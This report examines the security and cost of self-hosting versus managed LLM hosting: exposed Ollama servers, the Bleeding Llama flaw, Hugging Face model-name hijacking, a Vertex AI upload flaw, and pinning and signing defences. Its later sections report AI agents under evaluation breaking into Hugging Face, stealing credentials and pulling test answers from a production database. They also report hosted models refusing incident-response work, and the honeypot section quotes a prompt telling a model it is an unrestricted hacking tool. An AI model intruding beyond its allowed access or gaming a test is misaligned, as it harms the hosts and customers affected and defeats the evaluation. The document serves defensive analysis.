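Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%). On 3,091 of them, the model list contained marker entries with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address. Visitors probably used these entries to check that they could change the server and to recognize it later. Rapid7 also found 1,817 servers with models loaded from a bare IP address instead of a normal model library. An owner who ran such a model could unknowingly be using an altered chat template.

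These signs don't always prove that a stranger used the server, since an owner could load a model from another of their machines. But the method also misses strangers who only used the models already there, because sending a prompt adds nothing to the list. The true share of servers that strangers had used may well be higher.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that Lenhard's company, Vectoral, set up in late October 2026 to look like badly configured copies of Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, an average of about 1,100 a day for each server.

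Roughly three-quarters of the requests only checked what the server had, such as its models and software versions. About 6% of the addresses, or some 680, asked a model to write something. One visitor told the model it was now an unrestricted hacking tool and had it reply with a fixed phrase, presumably to test whether it would follow instructions. Most visitors seem to be looking for servers and not yet using them, but a list of open servers would help anyone who wants to use them later.

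*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), published on 23 October, describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The server's owner pays for the computing, and the attacker needs no account that an AI company could close for abuse.

SentinelLABS considered further kinds of misuse but did not observe them. An attacker could use other people's machines to write spam or phishing messages, or send traffic through a home connection to make it look like an ordinary household's. If a server could search its owner's documents, a stranger could ask it for a summary of them.

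SentinelLABS thought the most serious risk was "tool calling", the ability to use other software, which over 48% of the hosts advertised. But Ollama gives this label to any model that can write a properly formatted request for a tool. The program that called the model has to carry out the request. The figure therefore doesn't show how many servers were connected to files or other systems, and the number at serious risk is probably much smaller.

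### A flaw that leaked the server's memory

Anyone who can reach an Ollama server can also try to exploit security flaws in Ollama itself. In February 2026 Dor Attias, a researcher at Cyera, found one that let an attacker read the program's memory with three requests and no login. Cyera called it Bleeding Llama, and it received a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

Ollama lets users create a model from a GGUF file. A specially made file could cause the program to read past the end of a block of memory and pick up the data stored next to it. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports the flaw in versions before 0.17.1. The leaked memory could include anything that other programs had sent to Ollama, and Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* warns that the flaw is especially dangerous for companies that connect Ollama to coding assistants or internal tools. Operators could not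 have prevented the attack by choosing models carefully, because the attacker supplied the file.

The fix came fairly quickly, but the warning didn't. Indusface gives the dates:

1. On 2 February Attias reported the flaw to Ollama.
2. On 25 February Ollama shared a fix and asked Attias to request a CVE number. CVE is the public catalog of security flaws, which many administrators and security tools rely on to find out what needs updating.
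3. On 26 February Attias warned Ollama that operators would remain exposed if it released the fix without saying that it was a security update.
4. On 2 March Attias asked MITRE, which runs the catalog, for a number. Attias wrote again on 26 March, but MITRE did not reply to either request.
5. On 28 April another organization, Echo, assigned the number, and it published the entry on 1 May.

Ollama therefore had a fix after 23 days, but another 65 days passed before the flaw appeared in the catalog. During that time, people who install every update would have been protected, but those who wait for a security warning had no reason to act. An attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Hugging Face's quiet fix to Transformers in March left its users in the same position.

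Self-hosters can reduce the danger by leaving Ollama on its default address. If other people need access, a gateway with a login or a private network can control who gets in. The owner should also check that the server can't be reached from an outside connection, and install updates even when the release notes don't mention security. Many owners of exposed servers are hard to warn. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of nearly a fifth of the hosts it found.

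### What it costs

The cost of self-hosting depends mainly on how busy the hardware is. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, work through an example for a small company that buys an RTX 5090, a top consumer GPU, for $2,000. They compare it with GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, which cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens in January 2026 if input and output were equal. Electricity for the GPU comes to about $0.002 per million. At 30 million tokens a day:

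- Daily saving: 30 × ($0.23 − $0.002) = $6.84
- Time to recover the price of the GPU: $2,000 ÷ $6.84 = 292 days

At 1 million tokens a day the same calculation gives 8,772 days, or 24 years. The GPU would be obsolete long before then.

Knoop and Holtmann call 30 million tokens a day moderate use for a small team or department. That seems high for people who are mostly chatting. If a question and its answer together take 1,000 tokens, the team would have to ask 30,000 questions a day. A team that runs AI agents could reach that volume more easily.

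The example also leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer and of the person who maintains it. The saving is about $205 a month, so four hours a month of a technician's time at $50 an hour would cancel nearly all of it.

In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable result for small companies. They estimated that a $2,000 GPU running EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open-weight model, would pay for itself in 2.3 months compared with GPT-5. But they assumed that the GPU runs at full speed throughout office hours and produces about 127 million tokens a month, and they recommend it to small companies that use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million, GPT-5 would cost about $71 a month, so the GPU would take more than two years to pay off. They also leave out the costs of staff and maintenance.

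Renting a GPU doesn't solve the problem of idle time, because the rent is due whether or not anyone sends a request. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured this on an H100, a data-center GPU, at a rental price of $6.98 an hour. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
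|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The same GPU and model cost 24 times as much per token at one request a second as at full load. The server can process many requests together, so extra requests add little cost until it is full. After that, extra requests make users wait longer.

At January 2026 prices, GPT-5 nano would cost about $0.50 per million output tokens for requests of this shape, including the cost of the input. The rented GPU becomes cheaper somewhere between 10 and 25 requests a second. Few small organizations would need even 10 a second, which is 864,000 requests a day.

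Patil found that even at one request a second, renting the GPU was cheaper than using high-priced models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs $12 per million output tokens. But an 8-billion-weight model can't replace Gemini 3.1 Pro for many tasks. The rental price also assumes that somebody else is using the second GPU in the machine. A customer who had to rent both would pay about $15.20 per million tokens at one request a second. However, Patil turned off a feature that reuses work from repeated prompts, so a real server could be cheaper to run.

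Larger installations also cost money when idle. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $23 an hour, so a managed API may be the better choice if demand is low or comes in bursts. Participants at the Dutch workshop were also concerned about their country's high electricity prices.

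### What a managed host takes over

A host can keep its GPUs busier because it combines requests from many customers, whose busy hours may differ. This is an important reason why a managed API can be cheaper than a private server, even though the host has to make a profit. When demand rises, the host can move work to more machines, while a university with three GPUs has to limit its users or make them wait.

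With a managed API, the provider is also responsible for installing security updates, replacing broken GPUs and having someone available when the service fails at night. Once it learns of a flaw like Bleeding Llama, it can protect all its customers. A small organization running its own server would need at least two or three trained people to cover every day of the year, which could cost far more than the hardware.

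With a managed endpoint, the customer hands over less of this work. They still have to decide how many machines to run, and if billing is hourly, an endpoint with little traffic has the same cost problem as Patil's rented GPU.

Customers also can't check whether a host has installed an update, and a host that serves many people is an attractive target. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen customers' prompts from three hosting companies. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, dropped all three.

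## Hijacked model names on Google Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry

When a host builds a managed endpoint, it may fetch the model's files from Hugging Face by name. If an attacker has taken over that name, the host can install the attacker's model even though the customer did nothing unusual. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that this could happen on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, since renamed Microsoft Foundry. Both researchers work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

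### How a model's name becomes free

Hugging Face identifies each model by its author and title, in the form Author/ModelName. The author is a person's or organization's account, and no two accounts can have the same name at once. But when the owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name and create a model with the old title. Abandoning an account does not free its name, because Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor hands over their names, according to a reply on the company's behalf in *Claiming inactive username*, a thread on its forum.

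Saraf and Balassiano illustrate the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Other developers build DentalAI/toothfAIry into their software, and then DentalAI deletes its account. Requests for the model now fail with a 404 ("not found") error, which gives the developers a reason to investigate. If an attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious toothfAIry, the requests succeed again, and any software that still requests the model by that name loads the attacker's files.

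Users get no such warning after a model is transferred. Suppose a second company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working. If Dentalligence then deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload a different model called toothfAIry. This replaces the redirect, and the same software loads the attacker's model without an error.

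The weakness was already known. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns that reusing a repository's old name breaks the redirect to the new one. In 2023 the security company Legit Security demonstrated the same problem on Hugging Face. According to its report, *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted*, its researchers collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and checked whether each one redirected. They found tens of accounts whose former names were open to takeover. One was sberbank-ai, the old name of ai-forever, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

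According to The Information, Hugging Face said it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models. That process had missed sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face blocked the name by hand after Legit Security's report.

### The tests on Google's and Microsoft's catalogs

Saraf and Balassiano checked whether the author's account still existed for each Hugging Face model that Vertex AI offered for direct deployment. Several accounts were gone, but Google's catalog still listed their models with a green check mark. The mark meant that Google had verified that the model could be deployed, but it didn't show who owns the name now.

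The researchers registered one of the missing accounts and created a model with the old name. They put a reverse shell in it, like the one in the nullifAI models. When Vertex AI deployed the model, it fetched the new files, and the researchers gained access to the environment that ran the endpoint.

That environment was a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, so the attack did not give them control of a customer's whole account. But the container runs the model, so an attacker inside it could presumably read every prompt and change the answers.

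The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the endpoint's permissions. They described these as a first point of entry into the user's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do. Saraf and Balassiano removed both backdoors after the tests. They reported no real attacks of this kind and did not say exactly how many abandoned names either catalog contained.

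They also found vulnerable names on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, and in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub. Some of those names were in default settings and example notebooks, where a developer might not think to look.

### What the companies changed

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalog every day for models whose authors have disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This should catch most abandoned names before anyone takes them. If the scan only checks whether the author's account exists, it would miss an attacker who registered a deleted name before the next scan, though Google may check more than that.

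Microsoft's response is less clear. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that Unit 42 notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes a change only at Google. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* says Microsoft also took steps, but doesn't describe them. Microsoft scans "high-visibility" models in its catalog for malware and tampering before release, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. A model whose author has left is less likely to be in that group.

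Microsoft's current arrangement with Hugging Face probably offers more protection. Microsoft keeps the weights in its own cloud, so someone who later takes over a model's name cannot change Microsoft's existing copy. The weekly catalog updates could still bring in a hijacked model if they identify models by name alone.

Neither news report describes a change at Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the security company Sonatype, told Hackread that some other software hubs put a placeholder under a deleted name so nobody can claim it. Hugging Face could do the same for every deleted account, but it could then never release those names for reuse.

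*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes a related problem with the small apps people host on Hugging Face. An app's web address joins the author's name and the app's name with a hyphen, so two different pairs of names can produce the same address. The researchers saw 5,069 apps disappear in 30 days in spring 2025. Nine outside websites still displayed a deleted app whose address an attacker could claim.

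### The flaw in Google's upload software

Customers can also upload their own model to Vertex AI, which avoids the risk of a hijacked name on the hub. In June 2026, Unit 42 published a way to swap such a model during upload. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, traced the flaw to Google's Python software development kit (SDK), the library that customers' programs use to communicate with Vertex AI.

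The SDK first copies the model's files to a bucket, a named storage space in Google's cloud, and Google's service then reads them from there. No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, even if they belong to different customers. If the customer did not choose a bucket, the SDK built a name from the customer's project ID and the region. It created a bucket with that name if none existed, and otherwise used the existing one without checking who owned it.

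An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could therefore create the bucket first and let any Google Cloud user write to it. The victim's model would go straight into the attacker's storage. In Hadad's test, a program that started automatically whenever a file arrived then made the swap:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The victim's SDK finishes uploading the model |
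| 0.80 seconds | The attacker's program detects the file |
| 1.43 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious one |
| 2.46 seconds | Google's service reads the replacement |

The attacker had about 2.5 seconds, which is enough time for a program to act but not a person. The model was in a pickle-based format, so the malicious code ran as soon as the victim deployed the model and the container loaded the file. The attacker would also have had a copy of the original model, which matters if the victim had trained it on private data.

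The code sent out an access token, a temporary credential, for an account in the Google-owned project behind the endpoint. Hadad could use it to read models from other deployments in the same project, including a complete set of trained weights. The token also gave access to the names of the victim's database tables, lists of who could use the data, and some of Google's internal logs. Hadad was working in a test environment and did not report reaching another customer's models. This access was much broader than the limited container in the 2025 test suggested, although the two tests may not have reached the same kind of container.

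The attack worked only if the customer had not specified a bucket and the default bucket did not yet exist in that region.

Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026 and confirmed it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the SDK. Google added a random string to the bucket's name in version 1.144.0, on 31 March, and a check of the bucket's owner in version 1.148.0, on 15 April. Customers had to install the fix themselves because the SDK runs on their side. Hadad also recommends naming a bucket explicitly.

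### A pinned request and an unpinned one

The main defense against a hijacked name is to ask for one exact version. Here are two requests for DentalAI's model using the Transformers library:

```
from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry")
from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="abcdef1234567890")
```

The first gives only the name. The second also gives a commit identifier, for which the short string here is a stand-in. Git, the system that records a repository's history, computes the identifier from the files and their history, so different files have a different identifier. The two requests give different results on a machine that has no saved copy of the model:

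| Situation | Unpinned request | Pinned request |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI has changed the model | Newest version | Version the developer chose |
| DentalAI has deleted its account | Error | Error |
| DentalAI has moved the model to Dentalligence | Newest version, by redirect | Chosen version, by redirect |
| An attacker has taken the name | Attacker's model | Error, because the attacker's repository lacks that commit |

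An attacker who had kept a copy of DentalAI's repository could upload its whole history, including the commit the developer had chosen. The pinned request would then succeed, but it would fetch DentalAI's original files. After Legit Security's report, Hugging Face advised pinning to a commit so that the download fails if someone has hijacked the name.

The developer has to pin to a commit, because the publisher can move a tag such as "v1.0" to other files. If the model's settings file refers to code in a different repository, that code needs its own pin, which the developer sets in Transformers with a separate option, `code_revision`. A customer who deploys a catalog model with a button does not write the request, so the host would have to do the pinning.

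*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 popular open-source applications as they stood in February 2024 and found that only 47 (12%) specified a version of any model, counting tags as versions. Finding out which models a project uses is also laborious, since 236 of the applications mentioned their models only in the source code.

### Private copies and checksums

Users who pin a model still depend on Hugging Face to keep it available and return the right files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organizations with sensitive systems scan the repository, copy it to storage they control, and load the model from there. Later changes on the hub then don't affect the copy, even if the publisher deletes the model, but the copy keeps any flaws the files had when it was made.

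Copying a model can also break the link to the original version. Duplicating a model on the hub combines its history into one commit, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, so the original commit identifier does not exist in the copy. Whoever makes the copy should record which commit it came from and pin their own software to the copy's new commit.

A checksum, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, makes it possible to compare the two. With a method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum. *ASCENT* (2026), a study of language models with external memory, combined checksums with pinning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recorded the commit, which begins a09a35458c70, and the size and SHA-256 checksum of each of the four weight files, which total 15,231,271,888 bytes. Its software recomputes the checksums before every run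 and stops if one differs.

They were meant to keep the experiments repeatable, but the same check would catch a swapped file. In Hadad's attack, a checksum computed before the upload would not have matched the replacement, though Google's service would have had to compare the two before loading the model. Checksums also have to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, because any copied from a hijacked model's own page will match the malicious files.

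### Signed models

A checksum can show that a file has not changed, and a signature can also show who published it. With Sigstore, a common system for signing software, the publisher's program computes a checksum of the content and signs it with a cryptographic key. Sigstore ties the signature to an identity that the publisher has logged in with and records it in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. An attacker who registers DentalAI's old name could also sign a malicious model, but under a different identity, which the user would notice only by checking for the identity they expected.

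Nvidia signs the models in its own catalog, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking the signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check them automatically on Kubernetes before the server starts.

Publishers often sign only a model's weights, which leaves an attacker free to change the chat template or settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap, and concludes that signing and checking the entire set of files would prevent it.

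Signatures help least with the quantized GGUF files that many self-hosters run, because the developer signs the full-size weights and somebody else usually makes the smaller file. That person can sign it too, but the signature does not prove that they made it faithfully from the developer's weights. A user could check by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files byte for byte.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether this was possible for 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information, and in particular none recorded the full build environment (the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings). These can change the result. For example, some processors round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice.

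Liu and Tsai did reproduce some files, however, from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files in the most common format. Once they had also worked out the rounding setting and, for some models, how many bits each part used, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Better records could therefore solve much of the problem, although a conversion done without tampering will still reproduce any backdoor in the full-size weights.

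### What pinning blocks

Users who pin a commit also miss the publisher's later fixes, such as a corrected chat template or the removal of a security flaw from the model's Python code. The pinned commit may contain only pickle weights, even if the publisher has since added safetensors.

Developers already change their models less often than their other software. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects and found that developers had added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, about 14%. They changed software libraries three times as often. The study did not measure pinning, but it suggests that a pinned model could easily stay in use for years without review.

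Someone therefore has to check the publisher's repository from time to time, compare the new files with the old ones, test the new version and move the pin. Until the pin is moved, the pinned copy does not include the publisher's fixes.

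## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Pinning protects users from changes to a model they have already chosen, but it does not protect the private models, datasets and access tokens they keep on the hub. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems. Customers could not prevent or stop the attack, and they depended on Hugging Face to notice it, repair the damage and tell them what the intruder had seen.

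### Why a host has to keep its customers apart

A hosting platform runs files that other people made. Hugging Face converts uploaded datasets so visitors can view and search them, builds and runs people's apps, and loads their models to answer requests. Any program hidden in a pickle file or a model's custom code then runs with the permissions of the host's software. The security software company Elastic notes that the program's commands may look like the normal activity of one of the host's services.

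A self-hoster who opens a malicious file puts their own machine at risk, but a host that does so may put all its tenants at risk because they share its machines. Sharing lowers costs, so hosts have a financial reason not to give every customer separate hardware.

To share machines safely, a host has to treat every customer's job as potentially hostile. It can run each job in its own container or, for stronger separation, in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. The job should receive only the passwords it needs and should not be able to connect to the host's internal network. Each customer's files and requests should be stored where other customers' jobs cannot reach them.

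### What Wiz found in 2024

The security company Wiz tested this separation at several hosts in 2024. Its researchers signed up as customers and uploaded what each service was designed to accept.

Wiz uploaded a model with a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face and asked the hub's inference service to run it. The file ran Wiz's code on a machine in a cluster (a group of machines that work as one system) shared by many customers. The researchers then obtained the machine's credentials and used them to get further into the cluster. An attacker could have reached other customers' private models this way.

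Wiz found a second weakness in the system that builds people's apps. According to Wiz, a malicious app could have taken over the build cluster, and in theory the attacker could then have altered software that other customers ran. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that the flaws would have let an attacker tamper with the store of finished container images. Hugging Face fixed both problems.

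A real intrusion followed within two months. Dataconomy (2024) reported in June that Hugging Face had detected unauthorized access to Spaces, its service for hosting apps, and suspected that someone had read some of the passwords and keys app owners stored there. The company revoked the tokens it thought were affected and emailed their owners.

Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers, had a similar weakness. Customers package a model in a format called Cog, which produces a container with the model, its libraries and a small web server. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how its researchers made a Cog container that ran their own commands on Replicate's systems, and from there reached a queue that held requests from many customers. The Hacker News (2024) quotes Wiz as saying that an attacker could have obtained the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers.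 An attacker could also have changed the results, with little chance of a customer noticing. According to Cyber Security News, Replicate fixed the flaw promptly and no customer data was compromised.

The third service was SAP AI Core, which the German business-software company SAP offers for training and running models. Wiz started an ordinary training job there, got around the limits on its network connections and eventually became an administrator of the shared cluster. The researchers could reach other customers' files and their credentials for accounts with other cloud companies. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them in July 2024. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), a conference talk by two Wiz researchers, listed Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core together.

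### How the intruder got in

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruders were AI agents whose hacking ability it was evaluating.

The agents got in through the system that processes datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A dataset on the hub can include a settings file that describes where the data is and how to read it. A worker, which is a program that takes jobs from a queue, follows those settings automatically. The agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two faults in this step. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's later summary of them:

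1. HDF5, a format for scientific data, lets one file refer to data stored in another. The agents made the worker read files on its own machine and return them as if they were part of the dataset. They obtained the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained passwords and tokens.
2. The settings file could contain a template written in Jinja2, the language that chat templates also use. The worker ran the template without restricting it enough, so the agents could put their own code there.

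Elastic reports that the agents first tried to make the worker fetch credentials from the cloud provider's internal information service, but the loader blocked the attempt because it accepted only addresses on an approved list.

Once their code was running on the worker, the agents gained control of the machine hosting it. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud account and its clusters, then used them to enter several internal clusters. Wiz had taken much the same route in 2024, from an uploaded file to the machine's credentials to the rest of the cluster. Hugging Face had fixed the inference service, but the dataset system still ran customers' files where useful credentials could be reached.

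The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including the agents' preparations elsewhere. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of them took place on 11 July. Most of the actions failed, but an automated attacker can try again within seconds, so a few successes were enough.

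### What the agents reached

In its first announcement, Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. It did not yet know whether they had seen customers' data. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a fuller account:

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | What Hugging Face ruled out or did not find |
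|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets, apparently connected with the test the agents were taking | Effects on other public models, datasets, apps or packages |
| Customers' records | Technical records of searches in datasets | Access to any other customer records |
| Internal data | One database | Bulk copying, or changes made from the machines it examined |
| Credentials | Service credentials, and one stored secret containing 136 keys | Its controls blocked 84 other attempts on stores of keys and credentials |
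| Source code | A small number of code repositories, and permission to make changes | Unauthorized changes to code, or altered software sent to users |

OpenAI wrote that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. After a correction, Hugging Face said only that the names and files of the five datasets suggested a connection with the test.

The findings in the last column depend on what the logs recorded and which machines the company examined. Outside researchers later reported, based on public traces the agents had left behind, that the agents had also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages (Swarm traces, *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, 25 September).

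The damage was small partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the report, said that whenever the agents sent the cloud provider a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Carreira as saying that the agents were not trying to break things. A criminal with the same permissions might have deleted data or demanded a ransom.

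Self-hosters were also at risk, even if they had never used Hugging Face to run a model. Many of them install Transformers and other Hugging Face libraries, and an intruder who changed one of those libraries could have run code on their machines. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

### Repairs and advice to users

Hugging Face fixed both faults in the dataset system, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials that the agents had accessed. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had been active over a weekend, which suggests that a warning did not get attention quickly enough.

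The company advised users to check their accounts for recent activity and to cancel and replace their access tokens, which let programs act on the hub in a user's name. A thief with a token that allows changes could upload a malicious file to the user's repository, where it would appear to come from the real publisher. Anyone who had pinned an earlier commit would still get the old files. The advice was a precaution, since the stolen credentials that Hugging Face had identified belonged to its own services. After the 2024 intrusion, it had also recommended fine-grained tokens, which an owner can limit to particular repositories or to reading only.

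Customers could do little else, and had to wait 11 days after the first announcement to learn which customer content the agents had accessed. A company can examine the logs itself if its own server is broken into, although many small organizations would lack the logs or the skill. Hugging Face had both, as well as outside specialists, and published far more detail than most hosts do after an intrusion.

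### Why hosted models refused the investigation

During the investigation, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help them work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They started with leading commercial models, accessed through other companies' managed APIs.

The requests had to include the intruder's commands, its malicious code and traces of the connections it used to control compromised machines. The hosts' safety systems blocked many of these requests. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face concluded that the safety systems could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, because someone who wants to understand malicious code sends the same code as someone who wants to improve it.

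Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. AI agents using the model read the whole log and did the following:

- They put the intruder's actions in order.
- They listed the credentials it had touched.
- They collected signs of the attack, such as addresses and file names, that staff could search for elsewhere.
- They separated real effects from misleading activity.

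The model also helped decode most of the intruder's commands, which the agents had encrypted and split into pieces. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days.

Rob T. Lee, who wrote about the incident for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, describes logs full of the agents' commentary and of test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Even after the analysis, Hugging Face's team could not tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee co-wrote a longer report on the case and acknowledges an interest in promoting it.

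Self-hosting the model also kept the credentials in the logs away from a commercial host, which might have stored them for weeks. Hugging Face said that no attacker data, and none of the credentials that data referred to, left its environment. This can only apply to the work with GLM-5.2, because the earlier requests to commercial models had already sent some attack material to another company. A host may still store a request that it blocks. At that stage Hugging Face also did not know which company's model was behind the attack, so it could have been sending evidence to that company.

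Hugging Face advises other organizations to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it, before an incident happens. Lee agrees, and argues that permission to use a hosted model for security work is not an adequate substitute. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions another team that had a similar experience with closed models.

The advice is harder for a small firm to follow. Hugging Face already had GPUs and people who knew how to run large models. A smaller organization could rent a machine, but it would have to trust the rental company with the logs and have the model working before the emergency. A smaller model might do for some of the work, but Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 is little evidence of how well one would perform. The case also doesn't allow a fair comparison of quality between GLM-5.2 and the commercial models,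 because the commercial models refused so much of the task.

### The case for the safeguards

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the companies concerned.

The hosts know that they block some legitimate work. On 30 June 2026, about two weeks before the investigation, Anthropic re-released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a government restriction ended. In an explanation quoted by The Stack, Anthropic said it had deliberately set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. A wrongly blocked defender loses time, while an attacker who gets help could use it against many organizations, so a host may reasonably accept many false alarms.

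Attackers use hosted models. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It argues that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent all misuse.

A critic could answer that attackers will use open-weight models instead, so refusals mainly obstruct defenders. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July that their publishers advertised as having no safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, a later version of the model Hugging Face used, exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request.

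This weakens the case for the safeguards but does not defeat it, because a host's refusals can still keep attackers from using the strongest models. Those refusals matter less as open-weight models catch up. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, already considers open-weight models almost as good as the leading commercial ones.

The July intrusion is poor evidence against safeguards because OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the usual classifiers for the evaluation. The intrusion doesn't show whether a model with its normal safeguards would have done the same.

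### New access rules for defenders

Hosts can't identify a defender from the text of a request, but they can check who the customer is. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of a stronger version in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

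The program existed before the intrusion, but OpenAI only added Hugging Face afterward. Joining earlier would not have helped with Anthropic's models, because each host approves its own customers.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced a single level of access with three. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals as well as organizations and covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face was trying to do. The higher levels are for organizations that carry out authorized attacks to test security.

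Defense Access has conditions that matter in an emergency:

- Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The July agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half, so an organization that waits for an attack before applying could receive approval when the attack is almost over.
- An administrator may have to turn the access on for particular staff or projects after approval.
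- Applicants must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the program no longer allows long-lived keys at all.
- Approval covers an organization's own systems. A security firm that investigates incidents for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week.

The classifiers may still block some permitted work even for approved users, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

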